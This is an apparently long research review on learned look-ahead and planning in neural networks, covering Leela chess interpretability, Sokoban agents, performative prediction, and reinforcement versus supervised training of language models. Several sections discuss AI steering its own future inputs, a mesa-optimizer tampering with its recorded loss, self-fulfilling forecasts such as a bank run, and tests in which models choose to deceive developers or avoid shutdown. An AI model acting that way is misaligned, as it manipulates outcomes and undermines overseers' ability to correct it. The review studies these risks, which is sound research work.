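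In the middle layers, the square where White's follow-up move would land mattered far more than most others. Replacing its activations in the tenth layer reduced confidence by an amount equivalent to a fall from 50 to 13 per cent. The most damaging square in each puzzle, outside the few the researchers expected to matter, had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to 37 per cent. In later layers, the important information was on the landing square of the immediate move.

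One attention head, L12H12, accounts for part of that transfer. It often carries information from the landing square of the follow-up to the landing square of the immediate move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting the connection between those two squares to zero, one of about 1.5 million connections in the network, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50 to 18 per cent. Removing the head's 4,095 other connections at once had a much smaller effect.

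Other heads connect squares according to how a particular piece moves, such as squares a knight's move apart. Jenner and colleagues took the heads that matched the piece making the follow-up move and stopped them from carrying information away from that move's landing square. In the example above, this would block the information that a rook on h4 attacks the king. In 60 per cent of puzzles, the network's confidence in the right move fell by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50 to 18 per cent. Blocking heads for the wrong type of piece had little effect.

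The researchers also trained a probe to predict the follow-up's landing square from the network's activations. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The probe alone wouldn't prove that the network uses this information, but the experiments with patching and blocked connections show that the network's choice of present move depends on activations tied to the later one.

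The puzzles are an unusual sample, however. In 83 per cent of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece, compared with 47 per cent before selection. The results were weaker in the other 17 per cent. The experiments also follow one line of play, so they don't test whether the network compares several lines, which it would have to do to count as a learned optimizer.

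### How Leela's network was taught

It would be easy to credit Leela's look-ahead to self-play, but the network that Jenner and colleagues studied didn't learn from games of its own. Their appendix explains that it learned by supervised training on the output of searches that an earlier Leela model had carried out. The games came from a closed loop, but this network's outputs had no effect on them. (The researchers later trained it a little further so that it needed only the current position.)

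The result is therefore evidence that a network trained by prediction, with essentially the same loss as a language model, can learn to look ahead when its targets come from a planner. This network had an advantage over one that copies people, because a tree search had worked out the consequences of the moves in every position it learned from. Without running a search itself, it would have difficulty reproducing those choices from the surface features of the current position alone.

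### Longer lines and rival moves

Jenner and colleagues had studied the third move of a line, counting both players' moves. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the same network also uses information about the fifth move and, to some extent, the seventh. His probes were less accurate for later moves. For the seventh, their accuracy was low, though still better than on an untrained network.

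The head L12H12 also carried information back from the fifth move, so the network seems to reuse one mechanism at several distances instead of learning a new rule for each. But this mechanism matters most when the opponent captures on the square the player just moved to, and it matters more in lines that end in checkmate. In three-move puzzles where the reply lands elsewhere, no single head had much effect.

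Cruz also tested 609 puzzles in which the network was split about evenly between two good first moves. Disturbing the square of a later move in one line often made the network favour the first move of the other line, so the network carries information about the continuations of both moves. This is closer to search than following one line is, but it doesn't show that the network compares the moves directly. The probabilities of all moves add up to 1, so weakening one candidate tends to strengthen its rival even without a comparison. Cruz writes that he can't tell whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

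### Finding the right move and playing another

Leela's network doesn't always play the right move, even when it has computed it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) disabled the layers above each layer in turn to see which move the network would choose at that point. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the correct move was the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. By similar criteria, the network solved 23,601.

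The look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. The square where the follow-up move would land influenced the output as before, and a probe could identify that square up to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. But 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent the network played a quiet move instead of the solution. Its later layers increasingly favoured moves that kept its own king safe and reduced the opponent's threats.

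To test whether this caution was the cause, the researchers shifted the activations in one late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let the network solve 519 more but made it fail 129 that it had previously solved, so the caution is sometimes useful.

Sandmann and colleagues then checked whether the training targets for the forgotten puzzles would have been wrong. They ran the search from Leela's training procedure on these puzzles, and on average 93.1 per cent of its visits went to the correct move. The targets would therefore have been right if these positions had come up in training, but the positions most likely never did. The network seems to have learned caution from ordinary games, where it usually works, and applied it to positions where it doesn't.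 Self-play can correct such a habit only if the games reach positions where caution fails.

### Pushing boxes without a planner

Leela's network learned from a search, so its look-ahead could be copied from the search. Agents that play Sokoban had no planner to imitate. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push, such as into a corner, can make the level unsolvable.

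In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without a search program or a built-in model of how the game works. The network is recurrent, so it keeps an internal state that it updates over time. It solved levels it had not trained on, and it solved more of them when it could run extra steps of computation before acting. Extra steps would help a network that improves a plan step by step, but not one that has only learned fixed responses.

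Mohammad Taufeeque, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and colleagues repeated the work in 2024 and found that the trained agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more computation steps before it has to push anything. They could predict its later actions from its internal state and change what it did by changing that state.

Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan inside an agent of this design. By probing its activations, they could predict where it would walk and which way it would push the boxes, well before it did so. The plan became more accurate as the network ran more steps of computation. When the researchers wrote a different route into the activations, the agent tended to follow it. During training, these internal plans appeared at about the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computation.

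Together these experiments are strong evidence that an agent can learn to form and use plans from reward alone, but they don't show that acting is necessary for this. The network's design also helped, because the network can revise its internal state several times before each move, while Leela's network makes only one pass through its layers.

### The comparison that would settle it

None of these studies trained the same architecture on human moves and on self-play and then tested both networks for look-ahead in the same way. Silver and colleagues had a suitable pair of Go networks, but they measured only how well the networks predicted and played.

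The closest comparison in chess is between Ruoss and colleagues' largest network and the network that outputs Leela's move probabilities. The two had almost identical tournament ratings. Jenner and colleagues think Ruoss's network may also look ahead internally. But both networks learned from the output of a search, so finding look-ahead in both would be little evidence about whether networks learn it by copying people.

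Human moves partly reflect calculation, as human writing does, so a network could predict a sacrifice better if it calculated the checkmate that follows. But if most players miss the checkmate, a perfect predictor of human moves would give their mistake a higher probability than the winning move, even if it had worked out the winning line to predict the few who found it. Bad moves from a network trained on human moves therefore wouldn't prove that it lacks look-ahead, just as Leela's forgotten puzzles don't.

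A fair experiment would have to separate the effect of the positions from the effect of the target moves, because people supply both in human game records and a program supplies both in self-play. Ruoss and colleagues combined positions from human games with an engine's judgements. Training one copy of a network on the moves people played in those positions, and another on the engine's preferred moves, would isolate the effect of the target. Training a third copy on self-play positions with the same engine's preferred moves would test whether it matters who reached the position.

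Researchers could then patch and probe all the copies on the same puzzles, including puzzles that only an intermediate layer gets right. They would also have to match the copies for playing strength, perhaps by stopping the stronger ones' training early, since a weak network might lack look-ahead simply because it has learned less chess.

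## Does next-token training ever reward a model for steering what it will see later?

Within one round of training on a fixed corpus, next-token prediction doesn't reward a model for steering what it will see later, because the model's predictions can't change the text. But people publish, quote and act on what each model writes, so the next model may learn from text that the last one influenced.

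### Forecasts that change the outcome

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges him more interest, which makes default more likely. They write a model's expected loss, which they call the performative risk, as

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

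Here ℓ is the loss on one example z, and D(θ) is the distribution of examples that arises when people act on the predictions of a model with parameters θ. As in the objective for acting, the average is taken over a distribution that depends on θ.

A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data that its use produces, so retraining on those data would return the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that its own use would produce. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that, in general, neither property implies the other.

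Suppose a website forecasts whether a restaurant will be full, and diners like full restaurants. If the forecast is q, the restaurant fills up with probability 0.2 + 0.6q. Forecasts are scored by squared error, so the best forecast for any fixed set of records is the share of nights on which the restaurant was full. With an initial forecast of 0, the restaurant fills up on 20 per cent of nights, so retraining raises the forecast to 0.2. The restaurant then fills up on 32 per cent of nights, and after the next update on 39 per cent. With repeated retraining, the forecast settles at 0.5, where it is accurate and its expected squared error is 0.25.

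A forecaster who steered would announce either 1 or 0. The restaurant would fill up on 80 per cent of nights after a forecast of 1 and on 20 per cent after a forecast of 0, so the expected error would be 0.2 in both cases. For a forecast of q, the expected error is 0.2 + 0.2q − 0.2q², which is highest at q = 0.5. Retraining ends at that forecast, which is the only one that matches how often the restaurant fills up.

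Retraining misses the better score because it treats the records as fixed. At a forecast of 0.8, the restaurant fills up on 68 per cent of nights, so a lower forecast would fit those records better. Raising the forecast would make the outcome more predictable, and here that has a larger effect on the score, but retraining ignores it. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein and Hudson, 2023) shows that ordinary gradient training tends toward accurate forecasts for this reason. Reinforcement learning that treated the forecast as an action and its score as a reward would include the forecast's effect on the outcome, and could find the higher forecast that scores better.

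When the forecast has less influence, steering only exaggerates it mildly. If the probability is 0.45 + 0.3q, retraining settles at 0.64, while announcing 0.75 gives the lowest error, even though the restaurant would then fill up on only 67.5 per cent of nights. The error falls only slightly, from 0.230 to 0.225. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is suitably curved and the influence is weak enough, and that stable and optimal models are then close to each other.

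*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) develops methods for finding the optimal model by minimizing the performative risk directly, because that is the loss the model's user experiences.

### Model-written text in the next corpus

The restaurant's formula also fits a corpus that contains a model's own writing. Suppose people choose "while" over "whereas" half the time, and the previous model, which learned to choose "while" with probability q, wrote 60 per cent of the next corpus. The share of "while" in that corpus is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6q, which is again 0.2 + 0.6q. If the first model's rate is 0.7, the next two models' rates are 0.62 and 0.57, and later rates approach the human rate of 0.5.

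Always writing "while" would make the next corpus more predictable, but next-token training doesn't lead a model to do this. The incentive is also weaker under the logarithmic loss that language models use, because a model that gave "whereas" zero probability would incur an infinite loss when the word appeared. The loss would be lowest, at 0.665, if the model gave "while" a probability of about 0.83, compared with 0.693 at the human rate.

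The corpus can still drift. If editors change a tenth of the model's "while"s to "whereas", the rate of "while" settles at 0.43 instead of 0.5. Each model influences the text that its successor learns from, though training never rewards that influence.

### Which training methods find the steering answer

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study how a system's behaviour changes its own inputs. They call an incentive hidden if steering those inputs would improve the score but the learner wouldn't learn to do so even with unlimited capacity and training.

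Demski (2019), in *Partial Agency*, argues that supervised learning tends not to teach a network to follow this incentive, even when the network can tamper with its later examples. Suppose one part of the network makes a present answer slightly worse in a way that makes a later question easy. The gradient on the present answer weakens that part. The gradient on the later question strengthens every part that helps give the easy answer, including parts that did nothing to make it easy, which Demski compares to parasites. The tampering part takes all of the weakening but only a share of the strengthening, so it tends to lose influence. He calls such learning myopic, meaning that it scores each example without regard to its effect on later ones.

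In a comment on the post, Wei Dai objected that myopic training might still produce a mesa-optimizer whose goal is a low recorded loss. A capable enough one might tamper with the computer that stores the loss instead of answering well. Another commenter thought training was unlikely to produce such a complicated goal, but Demski agreed that myopia alone doesn't rule it out. Demski's argument is about what gradients reward, and a network can behave in the rewarded way for reasons that later lead it to behave differently.

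Demski's argument also assumes that training credits parts of a network separately. Krueger and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't. In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average 0, so the best forecast for each is 0. But if its forecast for the second number exceeds 0.5, the first number is exactly 0 at the next step. Steering this way adds at least 0.25 to the current squared error but removes the error on the first number at the next step.

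In the other test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its present reward by 0.5 and raises its reward at the next step by 1. The agent trains only on its present reward, so a properly myopic agent always defects.

Learners trained by plain gradient methods almost never steered. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, learners often steered in both tests. More frequent copying also made steering more common. Each learner had its own environment, so it kept the benefits of its own steering. The method copied whole learners, so parasites within a network gained no advantage.

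Moving the learners between environments meant that one learner's steering benefited another. This cut steering to near the level of plain training in most settings, but in one setting the agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

Q-learning, a value-based method, sometimes failed without any copying. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. An agent that usually repeats its last move mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and mostly defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. Cooperation can therefore look as good as defection in its records, although defecting always gives a higher immediate reward. The previous move is a confounder, and the resulting error happens to favour cooperation, the far-sighted choice.

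Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site on which showing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster and changed readers' interests more. Moving learners between environments didn't help in this simulation. The simulation assumes that articles change readers' interests, so it is evidence about the training method, not about real readers.

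Next-token training by itself resembles the plain methods that passed. It would be closer to the methods that failed if a developer ran several continually updated models and copied whichever one best predicted what its own users wrote later. Choosing models by their loss on fixed held-out text wouldn't have this effect, because no model can influence that text.

### When the predictor is part of what it predicts

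Even if training never rewards steering, a model might steer when people use it to predict the future. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) points out that the model's own predictions never affected the outcomes in historical data. Training on that data therefore gives the model no incentive to account for its influence, or to ignore it. Old text also includes people reasoning about how forecasts change events. A capable model asked for next year's share prices might therefore look for a forecast that will come true once people have read it, such as a forecast of a fall that sets off a sell-off.

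More than one forecast can be accurate when the forecast affects the outcome. Suppose the probability of a bank run is 0.10 if the published forecast is below 0.5 and 0.99 if it is above. Forecasts of 0.10 and 0.99 are both accurate, with expected squared errors of 0.09 and about 0.01. Retraining that starts from a calm period keeps the forecast at 0.10. A model that chose the forecast with the smallest expected error would publish 0.99 and make a run almost certain.

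Even a myopic model can be rewarded for steering here, because its forecast affects the outcome on which it is scored. Hubinger and colleagues worry that such a model would favour highly predictable worlds, and note that dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

Treutlein and Hudson give a reason to expect less steering. Training on historical data can teach a model to match its predictions to its beliefs, but it never rewards the model for using its predictions to influence outcomes, so the model may never learn to do that. When more than one forecast would prove accurate once announced, such a model would still arrive at one of them, but which one would depend on its starting point and method. In the bank example, it could predict the run without having chosen that forecast because a run is easy to predict. Hubinger and colleagues don't assume that models will generally maximize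 accuracy, and both arguments are theoretical.

One remedy they consider is to ask for predictions about a world in which nobody reads the answer. People could commit in advance to discarding the answer whenever a random number generator gives a certain result. They are pessimistic about this, partly because other predictive models might still anticipate the answer and act on it. They are more hopeful about asking only about the past, which a prediction can't change.

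Changing the scoring rule helps only in simple cases. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that when a forecast has limited influence on the answer to a yes-or-no question, a suitable scoring rule can make the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to an accurate one. This is impossible with more than two possible outcomes, and a next-token prediction has tens of thousands.

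### As the loop gets tighter

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, expect steering to emerge as models learn more directly from the effects of their output. They draw on active inference, a neuroscience theory that the brain reduces prediction error by either revising its expectations or changing the world to fit them. For example, someone who expects to be holding a cup of tea can either stop expecting it or pick up the cup.

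A language model already affects the world through published text, plans that people carry out, and other software. Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways these effects could feed back into training, from the loosest loop to the tightest. The model's output may end up in the next training corpus, developers may fine-tune on its conversations with users, or the model may learn continuously from users' replies. The researchers predict that closing the loop would lead models to learn to change the world to match their predictions, even if no one tried to make them more like agents.

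Kulveit's earlier post, *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (2023), gives the example of a model that finds a good way to explain a formula. People learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs, and the next round of training reinforces the computation that produced it. The post calls the claim that models influence their future inputs "borderline obvious" and the consequences of a tighter feedback loop speculative.

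The restaurant example supports the weaker part of this account. Retraining from a forecast of 0 moved the forecast to 0.5 and the share of full nights from 20 to 50 per cent, so forecasts can change what happens without any incentive to do so. But Demski's parasites weaken the claim that training would favour computations because they changed the world. When the explanation appears in blogs, the gradient reinforces whatever predicts it, including a computation that has only memorized the blogs.

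Filan (2024), in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, raises a more basic objection. A belief that doesn't match the world should be revised, while an unmet desire should lead to action that changes the world, and prediction error alone doesn't determine which should happen. Kulveit replies that some expectations are "fixed priors", which evidence doesn't revise, such as the body's expectation of its normal temperature. Because that expectation stays the same, a person who is cold puts on a coat. Without fixed priors, he says, the system would by default try to make its environment more predictable.

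Retraining revises a model's predictions each time, so it provides no obvious fixed prior. Some other part of training would have to keep a prediction fixed for the prediction and the world to be brought into agreement only by changing the world.

### Training on text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested one link in the loop, the effect of text about AI systems on a model's behaviour. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. About 1 per cent of some corpora consisted of invented documents, written by other language models, in which AI systems chose well or badly in high-stakes situations.

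The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any training as assistants.

| Training text | Scenarios covered by the invented documents (%) | Other scenarios (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45 | 40 |
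| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Extra text about aligned AI | 9 | 6 |

The good examples affected scenarios that the documents didn't cover, while the bad ones had no effect there. The filter removed general discussion of AI along with stories of evil machines, so the third row doesn't isolate the effect of those stories.

Later training as assistants reduced the differences but didn't remove them. When prompted to behave well, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on the ordinary corpus. The model trained on extra text about misaligned AI also ended up better than the ordinary one.

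This is good evidence that descriptions of AI can become partly self-fulfilling, at least in the choices a small model makes in hypothetical scenarios. But the researchers chose what the documents described, and the models they tested hadn't written them, so the loop was open. None of these models could have gained anything by influencing its successor's training text.

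## What does training on its own actions add to a model that already predicts well?

After pretraining, developers close the loop by having the model write answers, scoring them with a program, and training the model toward the answers that scored well. In networks small enough to analyse, the benefit comes from correct answers that the original training data didn't contain. In large models, researchers dispute whether the answers are new, because the model might have produced them occasionally without the extra training.

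### Sixteen tries at each question

The method rests on the policy gradient, which multiplies the gradient for each action by how well the whole run went. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, describes its version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model writes 16 answers to each question, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. Each answer then gets a weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

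where r_i is its reward and std is the standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive weight and lowers the probability of the rest.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right answer has a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, its weight is nearly 4, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, none differs from the average, and the model learns nothing from the question.

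DeepSeek applied this method directly to a base model, without supervised fine-tuning first. Over 10,400 training steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers also grew longer, and it more often checked its work or tried another approach, although it was rewarded only for the final answer and the format. Part of the improvement came in a jump at step 8,200, when the company doubled the maximum answer length.

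### What supervised training learns about a map

It's hard to tell why this works in a model of that size. *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) had already studied planning on a small scale, in transformers that learn routes through one fixed graph. It proved that a one-layer transformer can store all the connections this task requires. But next-token training didn't teach the model connections that were only implicit in the training routes. Two-token training can partly correct this, while adding layers or attention heads helped little.

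The loss penalizes connections missing from the training routes. In the simplified transformer, a node's score for leading to the target doesn't depend on the route's current position. If no training route to target 9 passes through node 4, training on every step of every route to 9 lowers node 4's score for that target, even if 4 does lead to 9.

The same group returned to the task in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), using a random graph of 100 nodes and a one-layer transformer with a single attention head. They trained the model on about a fifth of the connected pairs of nodes, with ten randomly chosen routes for each pair, and tested it on the rest.

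They assume that the model's prediction depends only on the target t and the current node j, which roughly matches where its attention goes. Under that assumption, supervised training has the lowest loss when

$$P(k \mid t, j) = \frac{N_{t,j,k}}{\sum_{k'} N_{t,j,k'}}$$

where N counts how often node k came next in the training routes. Suppose that ten routes to node 9 pass through node 5, and that six continue to node 2 and four to node 7. The best prediction is then 0.6 for node 2, 0.4 for node 7 and zero for node 4, even if node 4 offers a shorter way.

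A supervised model's training loss doesn't depend on what it predicts for pairs of target and current node that never occur in training. The model might handle a new pair correctly, but nothing in its training requires it to. When the researchers kept training on the same routes, accuracy on new pairs fell steadily.

### The same loss on different data

In policy-gradient training, the model writes its own routes and receives a reward of 1 for a valid route and 0 for any other. Wang and colleagues leave out any penalty for moving away from the model produced by supervised training, so the loss for each route is its reward times the ordinary next-token loss. Invalid routes contribute nothing, and the total is exactly the supervised loss on the valid routes the model wrote. Retraining a return-conditioned model on the games it wins works in much the same way.

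The advantage must therefore come from the data. When the model happens to write a valid route that the original data lacked, that route becomes a training example, and the improved model writes more new routes. In the experiments, policy-gradient training raised accuracy on new pairs, while further supervised training lowered it.

Together, the two results imply that a model fitting its supervised data perfectly would give zero probability to any step it had never seen on the way to a given target. It could recombine recorded steps when asked for a route between a start and target from its training data, but it would never try a new step, so policy-gradient training would add nothing. Exploration by sampling therefore needs either a model that fits its data imperfectly or questions that the data didn't cover.

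### Why the answers narrow

Without a penalty for moving away from the base model, a model trained with policy gradients eventually reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training pairs. But it wrote fewer and fewer different valid routes for each pair until only one was left, and its accuracy on new pairs fell as this happened.

Chance alone can make a model that trains on its own actions come to prefer one of two equally good routes. Suppose the model starts by picking each route half the time. In a batch of ten, it might write the first route six times and the second four times. Training on that batch moves the probabilities toward 0.6 and 0.4, and the model samples the next batch from the new probabilities. On average the updates favour neither route, but nothing restores the balance, so the model drifts toward one of them.

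The weights DeepSeek gives to answers should stop this drift on questions that the model always answers correctly, because then no answer is better than average. On other questions, correct answers still get positive weights, so one way of answering correctly can crowd out another.

The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the base model. If λ is the strength of the penalty, training settles where each next node k either has zero probability or has a probability proportional to

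$$q_{\text{base}}(k)\, e^{\,p(k)/\lambda}$$

Here q_base(k) is the base model's probability for k, and p(k) is the chance that a route through k is valid. Like a return-conditioned model, the result is a reweighted copy of an earlier policy. Suppose the base model gives 0.1 to a step that always leads to the target and 0.9 to one that never does. With λ = 1, the good step's probability rises to only 0.23, but with λ = 0.1 it rises to more than 0.999.

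A strong penalty therefore preserves the base model's mistakes along with its variety. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained on some pairs that the supervised stage had left out. Without the penalty, the model learned these pairs well but gradually forgot some of the old ones. A weak penalty gave the best balance between learning new pairs and retaining old ones.

### Learning values for each step

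Wang and colleagues also tried Q-learning, a value-based method that developers rarely use for language models. When the only reward was for completing a valid route, accuracy was near zero even on training pairs.

The model estimates the reward for moving to node k as the best estimate available from k onward, whether or not the graph has an edge to k from the current node. It isn't penalized for moving along an edge that doesn't exist. For a given target, the estimates for all steps short of the target therefore converge to the same value, and the model has no basis for choosing among them.

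The researchers then gave a reward of 1 for reaching the target and subtracted 1 for each step along an edge that doesn't exist. The estimates settle at 1 for a step that follows a real edge and can lead to the target, 0 for a step that meets only one of these conditions, and −1 for a step that meets neither. Because all good steps tie at 1, the model keeps its variety of routes. As with other value-based methods, the model can also connect nodes that no single training route joined.

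With these rewards, Q-learning did much better than the policy gradient on new pairs. It could also learn from routes that the base model had written. But the comparison is uneven, because Q-learning was penalized for each false step, while the policy gradient was scored only on the whole route. The proof also assumes that training keeps trying every possible next node for every target and current node, which is feasible with 100 nodes but not with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

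### Blocksworld

Blocksworld is a more familiar planning test. A language model reads descriptions of two arrangements of coloured blocks and has to list the moves that turn the first into the second. Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues turned the puzzle into a benchmark for language models in 2023. According to Wang and colleagues, models trained without reinforcement learning consistently did poorly in evaluations, while OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, can solve such problems.

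This history doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because o1 also writes out long reasoning before it answers. Wang and colleagues call the mechanism unclear. They also note that language-model agents without reinforcement learning have done well at practical planning, such as working out which software tools to call and in what order.

The paper's own test represents the puzzle as a graph whose nodes are the 73 possible arrangements of four blocks. An edge joins two arrangements if one move turns the first into the second. The supervised model trained on 50,000 routes that included every legal move at least once, yet it gave low scores to some of the rarer moves. Policy-gradient training corrected many of these scores, and Q-learning recovered nearly all the legal moves.

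The researchers trained the models on every pair of arrangements and compared only how well they had learned the legal moves. The check is therefore evidence that acting fills gaps in a model's knowledge of what each move does, but it doesn't measure whether the model can solve puzzles it hasn't practised.

### New rules for an old task

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison with an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that reads text and images. In one task, the model combines four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model follows directions through a city, which use compass terms such as "northeast" in training and relative terms such as "slightly left" in the test.

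Each test starts from one model that has already had some supervised training. One copy then gets more supervised training, and another gets reinforcement learning with the same amount of computing. The table shows the percentage of card games solved and of correct navigation steps under the new rules.

| Task under the new rule | Starting model | More supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
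|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation from text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation from images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The fall from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent probably reflects the model's wording rather than a lost ability to navigate. A model that answers "northeast" when the instructions require "slightly left" scores zero even if it has picked the right direction. Supervised training rewarded exactly the words in its examples, which were always compass directions.

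Reinforcement learning depended heavily on the model it started from, though. Without any supervised training, the base model wrote long, rambling responses from which the program couldn't extract an answer, and every run failed. Too much supervised training didn't work either, because reinforcement learning couldn't undo the model's reliance on the old rule.

Better examples may close part of the gap. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the data for supervised training to improve generalisation. It also cites work in which supervised training on a stronger model's answers matched or beat reinforcement learning. Both points fit the theory of Wang and colleagues, in which the two methods differ only in their data.

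### Does it go beyond the base model?

DeepSeek skipped the supervised stage partly because it suspected human examples would limit what the model could discover. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning helps a model discover anything. They used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of the model's k tries succeeds.

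Reinforcement learning can improve a model's success rate on a single try but leave it behind the base model when both get many tries. Suppose the base model solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 80 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single try rises from 16 to 40 per cent. With 256 tries at each problem, however, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

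Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with few tries, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 tries. As one training run progressed, accuracy on one try rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell.

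Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' successes. The researchers read the reasoning behind rare correct answers to school mathematics problems, and in 24 of 25 cases the base model had produced at least one sound solution. Passing a set of programming tests by luck is even harder than guessing a mathematics answer. The evidence that the trained model's reasoning was already probable under the base model is much thinner, because it comes from 16 responses to each of only two problems.

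A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning scored well above its base model at every k. In these experiments, then, learning to predict a stronger model's reasoning widened the range of problems a model could solve, while training on its own answers narrowed it.

Whether this means that reinforcement learning adds no ability depends on how many tries the model gets. On a 30-step plan with no chance to go back, a model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time succeeds about once in 800 tries, while one that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time succeeds more than half the time. The first model could have written every plan that the second writes, but only the second can plan when it gets a single try. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would contain the right answer given enough tries, and argue that a few hundred is a realistic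 number.

Training on its own actions can in principle take a model beyond its initial abilities, as it did for the self-play programs for Go, which improved far beyond random play. But those programs learned from a search, which DeepSeek's method lacks, and that method gets no training signal from questions the model never answers correctly.

A curriculum that starts with easier problems lets the model get some answers right early in training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims in its title, as a reply to Yue and colleagues, that such training can take a model beyond its base. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would do the same. When they increased the number of answers per question in training from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. The rise in *DeepSeek-R1*'s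 AIME score can't settle this question, because it measures accuracy on a single try.

### Rewarding thoughts that help prediction

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes one of two methods that apply reinforcement learning to ordinary text. The model reads the beginning of a passage, writes some reasoning and then guesses the next token. The reward is 1 if the guess matches the text and 0 if it doesn't. The model makes eight attempts at each passage, and training favours the reasoning that led to correct guesses.

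The model had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, but when it reasoned before guessing, it predicted only 3.3 per cent of moderately uncertain tokens correctly, compared with 41.6 per cent when it guessed directly. After training, it predicted 45.1 per cent correctly when it reasoned first. Its score on problems that require reasoning also rose, from 51.2 to 56.3 per cent, though the test had only 200 questions.

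Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, replace the yes-or-no reward with a graded one:

$$r = \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here x_t is the true next token, x₍<t₎ is the text before it, and c is the reasoning. The second term comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without reasoning. The reward is 0.92 if the reasoning raises the probability of the true token from 0.2 to 0.5, and −0.69 if it lowers the probability to 0.1. On average, the reward equals the amount by which the reasoning reduces next-token loss.

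This method works on models that haven't learned to reason, and nobody has to pick out the difficult tokens first. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 36.0 per cent on a set of mathematics and science tests after this training, compared with 30.9 after ordinary next-token training on the same text. After both versions went through the same later supervised and reinforcement learning, they scored 42.5 and 39.9.

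Both methods close the loop over the model's reasoning, but the passage stays fixed. If the model predicts "north" and the next word is "south", the story continues south, and the model gets no information about what lay to the north. Neither method rewards preparing for the distant future. In *RLP*, a thought that helps predict a word 50 tokens later gets no reward unless it also improves the prediction of the next token.

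### When something answers back

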